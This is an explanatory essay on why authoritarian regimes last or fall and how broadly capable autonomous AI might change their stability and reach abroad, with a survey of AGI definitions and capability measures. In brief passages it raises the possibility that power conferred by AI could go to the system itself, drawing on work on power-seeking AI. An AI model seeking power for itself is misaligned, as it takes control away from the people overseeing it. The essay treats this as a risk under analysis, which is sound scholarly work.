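# How advanced autonomous AI could affect the stability and international power of authoritarian governments

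## How authoritarian governments stay in power and act abroad

An authoritarian regime is the set of rules and people that governs a country without free and fair contests for power. Such regimes range from the Saudi monarchy to the Chinese Communist Party to Alexander Lukashenko's one-man rule in Belarus. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) reports that they govern roughly 40 percent of the world's countries. Dictatorships have taken part in every international war since the end of the First World War.

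Developers are now building AI systems that pursue goals over long tasks with little human direction. Such systems might do much of the work that rulers now get from informers, soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Whether this would help authoritarian regimes last longer or extend their reach abroad depends a good deal on why such regimes last or fall today.

### Leaders, regimes and states

A leader can lose office without the regime ending. Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the hope of ending his secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over, and the same group kept ruling by the same rules. A regime ends when those rules change so that leaders come from a different group or a different group decides policy. The fall of the Shah in 1979, for example, replaced Iran's monarchy with a clerical dictatorship. A state collapses when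 no government controls a substantial part of the territory, or when the country breaks up, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia did.

Commentators often conflate the fall of a dictator, the end of a regime and a transition to democracy, but these happen at very different rates. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, traced 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes brought a change of regime. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before they were ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. More than half of the regimes that ended were followed by another dictatorship, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

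Regime stability means the likelihood that a regime stays in power over a given period. A regime can be very stable even if it governs badly and its people go hungry. A measure that protects a leader from his colleagues may do little for the regime, or even harm it.

### How authoritarian rule ends

Regime insiders removed most of the dictators who lost office by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 316 such dictators, excluding those who left through natural death, elections, votes by ruling bodies or hereditary succession. Of the 303 whose fate Svolik could establish, insiders removed 205 (68 percent), popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, whether or not soldiers carried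 them out, so the count includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

The share of falls caused by coups is about half as large when regimes are counted instead of leaders. In the 2018 book, Geddes and colleagues attribute 35 percent of regime endings between 1946 and 2010 to coups, 26 percent to elections, 17 percent to popular uprisings and 8 percent to armed insurgencies. Insiders who rewrote the basic rules account for another 8 percent, foreign powers for 4 percent and the dissolution of the state for 2 percent. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from their definitions. A coup that replaces one general with another from the same clique removes the leader but not the regime, so Svolik counts it and Geddes and colleagues do not. Svolik also excludes elections, which ended about a quarter of the regimes. Citing his two-thirds as the share of *regimes*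 that insiders bring down is therefore a misreading.

Insiders still rank first in both counts, mostly because a coup needs far fewer people than an uprising. A coup needs the willing cooperation of a few officers, because the lower ranks usually obey orders, and it is typically over in a day or two. An uprising needs thousands of people to take a personal risk at the same time, each unsure whether the others will turn up.

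Since the Cold War, coups have accounted for a smaller share of autocrats' exits from office, and revolts for a larger one. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz), which extends Svolik's data to 2012, finds that military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but under 10 percent in the last decade of the data. The share who left amid revolt tripled over the post-Cold War period, from 4 to 12 percent. The data end before the run of African coups that began in 2020, so the decline in coups may be less permanent than it looked. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) calls mass uprisings the most common way dictatorships now fall. But it also reports that major nonviolent uprisings occur in fewer than 4 percent of the years that countries spend under authoritarian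 rule, and that nearly 60 percent of regimes have never faced one. Rulers today have reason to fear both coups and uprisings, and measures that reduce the risk of one can increase the risk of the other.

How much an authoritarian ruler has to fear depends on the kind of regime he leads. In a personalist regime, one man controls policy and appointments. In a military regime, other officers can restrain the leader, and in a dominant-party regime the party can at times do the same. In a monarchy, a royal family holds control. According to the 2014 article by Geddes and colleagues, military regimes had about a 13 percent chance of ending in any given year, and monarchies about 2 percent. Personalist regimes tend to end when their leader loses power, and coercion played a part in more than 80 percent of their endings. After losing power, 69 percent of personalist leaders were exiled, imprisoned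 or killed, compared with 37 percent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Military rulers more often negotiate their exit. A personalist ruler therefore has a strong incentive to seek anything that helps him stay in power.

However, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) find in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, a chapter of their book, that concentrating power in one man's hands makes military-led regimes more durable but party-based ones less so. One plausible reason is that a party that has lost its say over appointments is poorly placed to choose the next leader.

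### What supporters cost

Svolik distinguishes two problems that a dictator faces. The problem of control concerns the masses he excludes from power, and the problem of power-sharing concerns the allies he needs to govern. No court can enforce a bargain between him and his allies, so their only real protection against him is the threat to replace him. The only real way for him to guard against them is to make replacing him unattractive or impossible.

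Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow turned the first of these, making replacement unattractive, into a theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call the people whose support a ruler needs in order to stay in power the winning coalition, and the wider pool from which he could draw them the selectorate. An invented example gives the idea. Suppose the state takes in $1 billion a year, the selectorate is a million people, and the ruler needs *W* of them. A rival can promise to share out the entire billion among his own *W* supporters in his first year. After that he will keep only the people he needs, and since any of the million would do, a defector has only a *W*-in-a-million chance of a lasting place. Supporters who stay put are sure of theirs. If they look ten years ahead, the ruler must pay each of them at least *p* a year, where

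10*p* = $1 billion / *W* + 9*p* × (*W* / 1,000,000)

The left side is ten years' pay from the current ruler. The right side is one year of the rival's best offer, plus nine years' pay at the going rate multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

| Size of coalition | Rival's best first-year offer to each | What the ruler must pay each, per year | Total bill per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | about $100,000 | about $100 million |
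| 100,000 | $10,000 | about $1,100 | about $110 million |
| 500,000 | $2,000 | about $360 | about $182 million |

With a small coalition, each supporter grows rich and the ruler still keeps nine-tenths of the budget. As the coalition grows, the total bill rises even though each supporter gets very little, and at some point the ruler does better to spend on roads or clean water, which benefit all of them at once. The price of a supporter also depends on the size of the selectorate, the pool from which supporters are drawn. If the coalition stays at 1,000 but the selectorate shrinks to 2,000, the price rises to about $182,000 each, because a defector now has an even chance of a place in the rival's coalition. Supporters cost less when substitutes are plentiful, so machines that could do some of their work would affect the calculation.

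Geddes and colleagues agree with the theory that the group a dictator needs is central, but object that looking only at its size leaves out too much. A junta and a strongman might have coalitions of equal size, but only the junta's members can overrule their leader. They add that the original model takes the size of the two groups as given and so cannot explain why regimes change. Later work loosened that assumption. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue that leaders liberalize when the masses are the greater danger and share power with fewer people when insiders are. To test this, they first estimate the risks of revolution and of a coup from facts such as the leader's health, which lets them include threats that never materialize.

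### Whom to believe and whom to arm

Money buys support only if the ruler can tell who really supports him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma: the more a ruler represses people, the less he learns about what they really think, because frightened people praise him whatever their opinion. In Romania in 1989, after riots in the town of Timişoara, Nicolae Ceauşescu's government called a rally in Bucharest at which he meant to condemn the rioters. Had he understood the public mood, he probably would not have held it. The crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the streets, but as protests spread the army refused to go on using force. Three days later he was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial.

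Ceauşescu's end also shows that weapons are of little use to a ruler when the people holding them will not fire. A ruler wants subordinates who are both able and loyal, but those best able to do the job are also best able to overthrow him. This is known as the loyalty-competence trade-off. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, whose model the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first of this trade-off, illustrate it with a dictator and his vizier. A capable vizier can judge which plots are likely to succeed, so he knows when he would gain from betraying the dictator. A less capable one cannot, so betrayal is riskier for him. Weak dictators therefore have a motive to hire mediocre subordinates, and they get bad advice and botched work as a result.

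The same trade-off can be fatal with armies. In 1958 the Iraqi monarchy mobilized units to support the king of neighbouring Jordan, but they marched on Baghdad instead and killed the royal family. Coup-proofing means arranging the armed forces so that they cannot easily seize power, which often makes them less able to fight. James Quinlivan's 1999 study of Middle Eastern regimes is the classic account. Rulers put relatives and members of their own ethnic group or sect in key commands, build a second armed force beside the regular army, and set several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another. Saddam Hussein did much of this after the Gulf War of 1991. He created a Special Republican Guard under his younger son and filled it with kin from his home region and men from loyal tribes, who had good reason to expect ruin if he fell. They fought for him through repeated uprisings in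 the 1990s, and the regime fell only when the United States invaded.

A loyal guard also gives a ruler the nerve to interfere with the regular army. In the 2018 data of Geddes and colleagues, dictators who had not yet meddled with military promotions began to do so in almost 10 percent of years if they had a loyalist paramilitary force, and in just over 5 percent if they had none. Party militias and irregular forces raised against rebels had no such effect, which suggests that personal ties to the dictator matter more than the number of armed men on his side. (The direction of cause is less certain: a dictator who already feels secure may be the one who dares to build a guard.)

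Chin and colleagues argue that a unit stacked with loyalists may fight badly and gather poor intelligence but can still shoot unarmed protesters, which takes far more loyalty than skill. They expect fewer uprisings where the ruler personally controls the security forces, partly because such forces break up small protests early and partly because people stay home when they expect to be shot at. In Turkmenistan, one of their cases, the first president filled the security services with members of his own clan, and in 1995 they dispersed protests of a few hundred people before anything larger could form. Other scholars dispute the general claim. Alexander Taaning Grundholm argued in 2020 that protest is more likely to bring down personalist dictators than other dictators. The disagreement may come partly from what each side measures, since Chin and colleagues look at the ruler's control of the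 security forces rather than at personal rule as a whole.

### Power abroad

Power projection is a state's ability to use force or exert influence beyond its own territory. It requires forces that can fight, the logistics to move and supply them far from home, money to sustain the effort, information about the adversary, and the will to bear losses. Lacking any one of these can greatly reduce the value of the others. A huge army with no ships, tankers or spare parts threatens only its neighbours, and a well-equipped army achieves little if its government withdraws it after the first thousand deaths. Influence short of war, through loans, arms sales, broadcasting or hacking, does not put soldiers at risk but still requires money, information and skilled people.

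A ruler's actions abroad depend partly on how secure he is at home. Measures that protect him from coups can make his army more likely to lose battles. Several studies have found that dictators who fear punishment after losing office start more wars. The 2014 article by Geddes and colleagues offers preliminary evidence that leaders who fall together with their regimes have the most reason to fear punishment, especially when another dictatorship follows. A regime that feels safer at home might therefore be less inclined to risk a foreign war, even as it becomes better able to fight one.

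A ruler depends on four things at home and abroad. He needs information about both his officials and the public, but fear leads people to withhold much of it. He needs enforcers who will obey even brutal orders; Ceauşescu's army eventually stopped obeying. He needs reliable tools, meaning weapons, records, communications and ministries that do what he intends and are not secretly controlled by someone else. And he needs revenue to pay his coalition and fund the other three. Watching ordinary people through networks of informers has long cost more than many dictatorships could afford. Some rulers live off oil or foreign patrons, but most still get a large part of their revenue from people who work and pay taxes.

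## What counts as broadly capable autonomous AI

Broadly capable autonomous AI is AI that can pursue goals over long tasks in many fields with little human direction, whether or not it matches humans at everything. This definition requires both breadth and autonomy, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. AI with both could affect all four of the things a ruler depends on. A face-recognition network, by contrast, can identify protesters but cannot arrest them or add to the ruler's revenue.

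### Breadth and autonomy

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do to a given standard. The measure needs a standard because a chatbot will attempt almost any task, from drafting a decree to planning a supply route, but the attempt is of little use if no competent official would accept the result. Autonomy is how much of a task the system carries out without a person choosing or checking its steps.

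Autonomy can refer to what a system is able to do alone or to what its owner lets it do alone. A ruler might own software that could run a police district alone and still require an officer to sign every arrest warrant. He might let the same software act alone in the tax office but not in the palace guard. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, note that developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and choose not to let it act autonomously, or allow it more autonomy in some settings than in others.

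For a dictator, a rough measure of an AI system's autonomy is how many people must still cooperate to carry out his orders. Software that drafted Ceauşescu's orders faster in 1989 would have left him just as dependent on soldiers willing to shoot.

### Definitions by capability

The most demanding of the common definitions comes from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It defined high-level machine intelligence, also known as human-level machine intelligence, as the point where "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The definition could therefore be met before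 anyone had installed such machines, but not if they still fell short at even one relevant task, such as wiring houses.

Small changes in wording move the forecasts by decades. The combined forecast in that survey gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but when the question was about machines doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the gap is puzzling, and Grace and colleagues could not explain it. They suggest that some respondents may have thought only of physical work when asked about occupations, or may have considered adoption despite the instructions.

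The gap persisted in the next round, presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The two dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. The survey took place in December 2024 and probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws from. In spring 2026, an expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives before 2100. That test leaves out physical work, which makes it easier in one respect than the survey's, yet the panel's date is later than 2042. All these dates are little help in estimating when a ruler could begin to rely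 on machines instead of people, because he would need machines to do far fewer than all tasks.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems on two axes instead of setting a single threshold. The performance axis runs from "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled human, through "Competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th) and "Virtuoso" (the 99th) to "Superhuman". The other axis separates narrow systems from general ones, which handle a "wide range of non-physical tasks" and can learn new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman and narrow. A system would count as a Competent AGI if it did most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill. They don't specify what percentage of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and below 100.

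Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these levels depend on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. A simple split between narrow and general is too crude here. Software that could run a state's censorship, tax collection and border checks, and nothing else, would not be general, but calling it narrow would not be useful either.

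Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale of six levels, from no AI, through AI as a tool or consultant, up to AI as an agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses that this scale describes how people and systems share the work and does not affect a system's capability rating. It also cautions that the choice of benchmarks and any future revision of the levels remain linked to the company that wrote them. At the top level, Morris and colleagues treat it as implicit that the AI acts roughly as people intend without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. The term "broadly capable autonomous AI" carries no such assumption, because whether a ruler's AI would do what he wants is a question for evidence, and assuming the answer would hide one of his biggest problems.

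In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith puts the weight on agency and asks less of breadth. His systems have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they "outperform the best humans on some set of tasks" that confer significant power in today's world. His examples, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes, include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, and persuasion.
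- Agentic planning: they "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

A system could satisfy all three and still be useless at most jobs. To satisfy them, it would need to beat the best humans, but a ruler may be content with much less, since an informer, for example, does not have to be the best in the world.

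In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised services, each with a bounded job, that together cover the tasks people want done, including developing new services. The collection as a whole has to be broad, but it requires no single general system, and no service needs goals beyond its own job. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists the idea among the possible forms of advanced AI, next to human-level AI and superintelligence.

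### Definitions by impact

Other writers define advanced AI by its effects on the world. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, described transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, quotes him but uses a weaker definition, AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power." Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, also grade AI by how much it changes society.

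Defining AI by its impact works well for marking out a field of research. Nobody knows which capabilities will matter most, and Dafoe wants researchers to keep watching a wide range of them, including achievements that look minor at the time. He observes that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. An impact definition also avoids assuming that AI must match humans before it matters.

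A definition of transformative AI by its effects does not work as a premise in an argument about those effects. Under Karnofsky's definition, the claim that transformative AI would change society enormously means that AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did would change society enormously. No evidence could count against that, so we learn nothing from it about any actual system. Dafoe's definition leaves a little more room because a radical change in welfare alone is enough to meet it. AI that doubled human life expectancy would qualify, and whether it also strengthened dictators would remain an open question. But someone who uses "transformative" to mean that AI radically changes power, and then argues that transformative AI would redistribute power between rulers and ruled, has assumed most of the conclusion.

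Software that does office work as well as the median clerk might not let a dictator dismiss half his civil service. He may employ many of those clerks because their salaries keep their families loyal, and dismissing them could lose him that loyalty. Predictions that infer an effect from a capability alone can therefore be wrong. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a similar gap between generality and social change. To change society, a general technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to complementary inventions.

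Carlsmith's definition has a mild form of the same defect. He counts only tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", so his systems can, by definition, do things that confer power. But the definition leaves open whether that power would go to the ruler, the engineers who run the system, a foreign supplier or the system itself, and a regime's stability depends mostly on which of them gets it.

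### Four test cases

| Case | High-level machine intelligence | Morris and colleagues | Carlsmith | Broadly capable autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition network | No | Narrow, possibly Superhuman | No, because it makes no plans | No |
| Adviser that never acts | Only if it could do the work itself | General, used as a consultant | No, because it executes no plans | No: broad, not autonomous |
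| Expert cyber agent that cannot do physical work | No | Expert, probably narrow | Yes, if it beats the best humans and has strategic awareness | Borderline |
| Thousands of specialised services under one command | Yes, if together they can do every task | Each narrow, the whole perhaps general | Only if the services also plan for the whole | Yes, if few people have to run it |

Every definition based on capability clearly excludes the face-recognition network, because it does not pursue a goal through a series of steps, even if it runs unattended day and night. A definition based on impact could include it. If the network kept a regime in power for an extra fifty years, it could arguably count as transformative in Dafoe's sense, even though it is the least capable of the four.

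An AI that only gives advice is harder to classify. It might answer any question on policing, war or finance better than a ruler's best ministers, but people would have to carry out its recommendations. It could help with the dictator's dilemma, since software has no career to protect by flattering him, although it would still depend on reports from people who do. The ruler would also still need obedient enforcers. However, an adviser that writes good instructions becomes an agent once someone connects it to software that executes them, so a ruler who owns the adviser may need only a short engineering project to turn it into an agent.

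The capability definitions differ most on the cyber agent. Suppose it breaks into networks better than any human team and plans its own operations for days, but cannot drive a truck. It would not qualify as high-level machine intelligence, because that standard includes physical work. Such work may come late, since respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would be able to wire a new home within 17 years. Morris and colleagues count physical skill towards a system's generality but don't require it. The agent's weakness on their grid is that it does only one kind of work. It might fully meet Carlsmith's definition. On the two scales used here, it is high on autonomy and low on breadth, although hacking requires more breadth than the name suggests, since an intruder may have to read foreign documents, write code and fool a system administrator by email.

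Whether thousands of separate AI services count as broadly capable autonomous AI depends on what counts as the system. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, used a definition in which machines need only be "collectively able" to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. Under that definition, a ministry full of single-purpose programs could qualify. If ten thousand officials pass work from one service to the next, the arrangement is a computerised bureaucracy, and the officials can stall it or sell its secrets. But if a coordinating program assigns the work and a dozen people supervise, the ruler has something close to a single autonomous system, even if an engineer would describe it as thousands of small ones.

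### Where the systems of late 2026 fall

Published ratings on the levels of AGI are out of date. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" in September 2023, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave systems from about 2024 the same rating. Newer tests give a better picture, though each covers only part of the two scales.

The most widely used measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of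 Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure shows only that the model has reached the limit of what those tasks can measure.

These hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs, and METR's tasks come mostly from software work. A success rate of one half is also far below what most offices would accept. A plan that needed five such tasks in a row would succeed about 3 percent of the time if failures were independent and nobody corrected them. A ruler can raise those odds by having people check each step, but he would still need people he can trust.

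ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing breadth, the ability to cope with the unfamiliar. It puts a system into interactive environments whose rules it has to work out by trial, and humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 percent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent on a harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The higher score is still relevant to governments, because they would buy or build the surrounding software along with the model. It also shows how much of a system's competence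 can depend on software outside the model that someone has to design for the job.

Neither test establishes how broadly capable these systems are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels of AGI, finds that existing tests leave out much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, but that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve.

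The best systems of late 2026 are clearly not high-level machine intelligence. Whether any of them is a Competent AGI is a matter of judgment, because there is no agreed list of tasks. Under the looser definition used here, they probably qualify for some work done entirely on computers, especially software, where they can complete long tasks with little direction, often correctly. There is much less evidence that they could run a tax office or an intelligence service with comparable autonomy, and these tests provide no evidence that they could police a street.

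## Whether AI short of human level could have comparable strategic effects

AI that matched people at everything could replace nearly all labour, including that of soldiers and clerks, and could carry on AI research without human help. The systems of late 2026 can do neither. They could still change the power of governments by a similar amount if five claims hold:

1. National power turns on a limited set of tasks.
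2. AI can surpass people at those tasks before it matches them at everything.
3. Large numbers of copies, high speed and low cost make up for gaps in skill.
4. Governments can put the systems to use.
5. Rivals do not cancel the gain.

Most of this argument appears in Dafoe's 2018 research agenda. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more vivid account of what AI could do for dictators, but his account supports the argument less directly. The "powerful AI" he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works unaided for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It falls short of human level only in lacking a body, and it could direct robots. The essay explains why Amodei fears superhuman AI, but it gives much less reason to think that less capable AI could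 have comparable strategic effects.

### A short list of tasks

Dafoe imagines a leading AI lab that expects to reach superhuman skill in "strategic domains" within 6 to 24 months. His examples include lie detection, hacking, persuasion, engineering, AI research and the analysis of intercepted signals and images. They do not include work such as plumbing and childcare, which countries already have people to do. AI that improved only the scarce skills could shift the balance between two countries even if their other abilities stayed the same. The atomic bomb had a somewhat similar effect, changing the standing of the states that had it while leaving most people's work unchanged.

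Dafoe suggests that AI's effects could be comparable to those of the nuclear or even the industrial revolution. AI would have to do far more to match the industrial revolution, because industrialisation made countries powerful by changing most kinds of work. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic leadership has gone to the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely, even when others led in the newest industries. Germany was ahead in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing through more of its economy. If Ding is right, a state could lead the world at hacking and still decline. The claim about a short list is therefore more convincing for coercion than for long-run wealth.

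### Uneven skill

In 2018, game-playing programs were far better than humans at some games and far worse at others. Dafoe expected this unevenness to persist. He thought it plausible that general intelligence would be much harder to build than AI that was superhuman at surveillance, hacking or even invention.

He also reported the opposing view, which many thinkers find plausible, that one core faculty lets people learn a new field from a few examples. A machine with that faculty, even at the level of a four-year-old, could combine it with superhuman memory and speed and master one field after another. It would then gain the strategic skills at about the same time as all the others, and governments would have little time with AI that had only some of these skills.

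The evidence so far suggests that AI capabilities are uneven. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Yet the company still finds large gaps in its models' judgement about which goals to pursue. These are a developer's figures about its own products, and the coding task has a fixed measure of success, unlike a task such as judging whether a general is loyal.

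### Copies, speed and cost

A government with one capable model can run many copies of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They attribute this partly to the computing power used in the largest training runs, which increases about 4.5-fold each year. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements made after the initial training give roughly another threefold gain. Together, these changes improve the best models as much as a more than thirtyfold annual increase in computing power would.

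Extra copies of an AI system help most when the work splits into separate pieces and success is easy to tell from failure. If a hacking agent has a 1 percent chance of getting into a network on each try, 300 independent tries would give it about a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once, and it would be easy to check whether a try had worked.

Suppose a ruler asks a model whether his defence minister is plotting against him, and the model answers such questions correctly 60 percent of the time. If he asks 101 copies and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If they all err together, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time, and the ruler may not find out whether their errors are independent until the minister acts against him.

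In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a task well suited to copies of an AI working in parallel. The agents researched whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap the strong model closed between the weak model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

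### The slowest step

Even very fast machines may do little to speed up a process that also depends on people. Suppose a security service takes 100 days to get from a tip-off to an arrest: 90 days to collect and read evidence, and ten to get approval and send officers. Software that did the reading and collecting instantly would still leave the ten days. The service would be ten times faster, and no further improvement in the software could make it faster than that. In general, if machines do a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

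1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that machines do | Speed-up if machines are 10 times faster | If 100 times faster | If instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The best reason to doubt that AI short of human level could have strategic effects comparable to those of human-level AI is that the work left to humans limits the overall speedup. If AI does half the work, the whole job can go at most twice as fast, however fast the AI is. Raising AI's share from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit tenfold, so the last few tasks that AI learns could matter more than all the earlier ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of the company's code.

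The calculation assumes that the remaining tenth of the work stays the same, but organisations can rearrange or drop it. Suppose the security service spends eight of its ten days waiting for a judge's warrant. If the ruler abolishes warrants, the arrest takes two days, a fiftieth of the original time. A dictator can drop such a step more easily than a government that answers to courts. But this may harm him if the judges were also stopping the police from acting on bad tips and arresting people who are useful to him.

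Anthropic responded to its own bottleneck by having Claude review code too. It calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot service. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so Claude's review adds something to theirs. But the other two-thirds would have got past both, and the estimate doesn't measure how many more would get through without human reviewers.

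Some slow steps are hard to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, which has to wait for experiments. They also expect human decisions to lag. They calculate that if history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A dictator who insists on approving every important decision would limit how fast his government could act.

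### From invention to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would transform society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Ding argues that to spread a technology through its economy, a country also needs large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

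Early data on AI use are consistent with this. In a 2025 report on its Economic Index, Anthropic found that use of Claude rises strongly with national income. Use in Singapore was 4.6 times what the size of its working-age population would predict, while use in Nigeria was 0.2 times. But these figures cover one company's product and are weak evidence of what an interior ministry could do with a large budget.

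A secret police force can adopt AI more easily than an economy can, because it is a single organisation whose chief can order everyone in it to use a new system. Officials who stand to lose their posts or bribes may still obstruct the order, but the ruler does not have to wait for millions of firms to reorganise. The objection that AI will spread slowly therefore applies much more to its effect on national wealth than to its use by a single agency.

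A government also needs access to the systems. Amodei observes that most non-democratic countries apart from China have no company at the frontier of AI. Some host large data centres, which their governments could seize and use to run advanced models. He considers this less dangerous than China's position because a government that can run a model cannot necessarily build a better one.

### What rivals can undo

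If every country gains from AI, the balance of power may not change. Defenders can use drones against enemy drones, and can use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do. But Amodei argues that such defences work only for countries with comparably powerful AI, and he worries that the leading country could steadily extend its lead by using each generation of AI to build the next.

That reply is weaker for AI short of human level, because a rival that is slightly behind may have systems good enough for the purpose. Dafoe recounts AI researcher Yann LeCun's prediction that narrow defensive systems will beat general ones because specialists outperform generalists. Dafoe points out that, by the same reasoning, narrow offensive systems should beat general ones too. If so, having the most general AI would not guarantee a country's security against a less advanced rival.

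How quickly defenders fix software flaws may decide who gains from AI in cyber operations. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a defensive effort. Fixing flaws then replaced finding them as the slow part of defence. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so attackers could have the advantage for a while even if both sides have equally good AI. That advantage shrinks as defenders install the fixes.

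Rivals might also intervene before a country gains any advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a situation in which countries hold back AI development by sabotaging one another's projects or threatening to. Barnett and Scher think this is stable only if countries can see what their rivals are building. Such monitoring is probably possible now, because training the leading systems takes many thousands of advanced chips. If less capable AI were enough for a strategic advantage and took fewer chips to build, a project would be harder to detect and stop.

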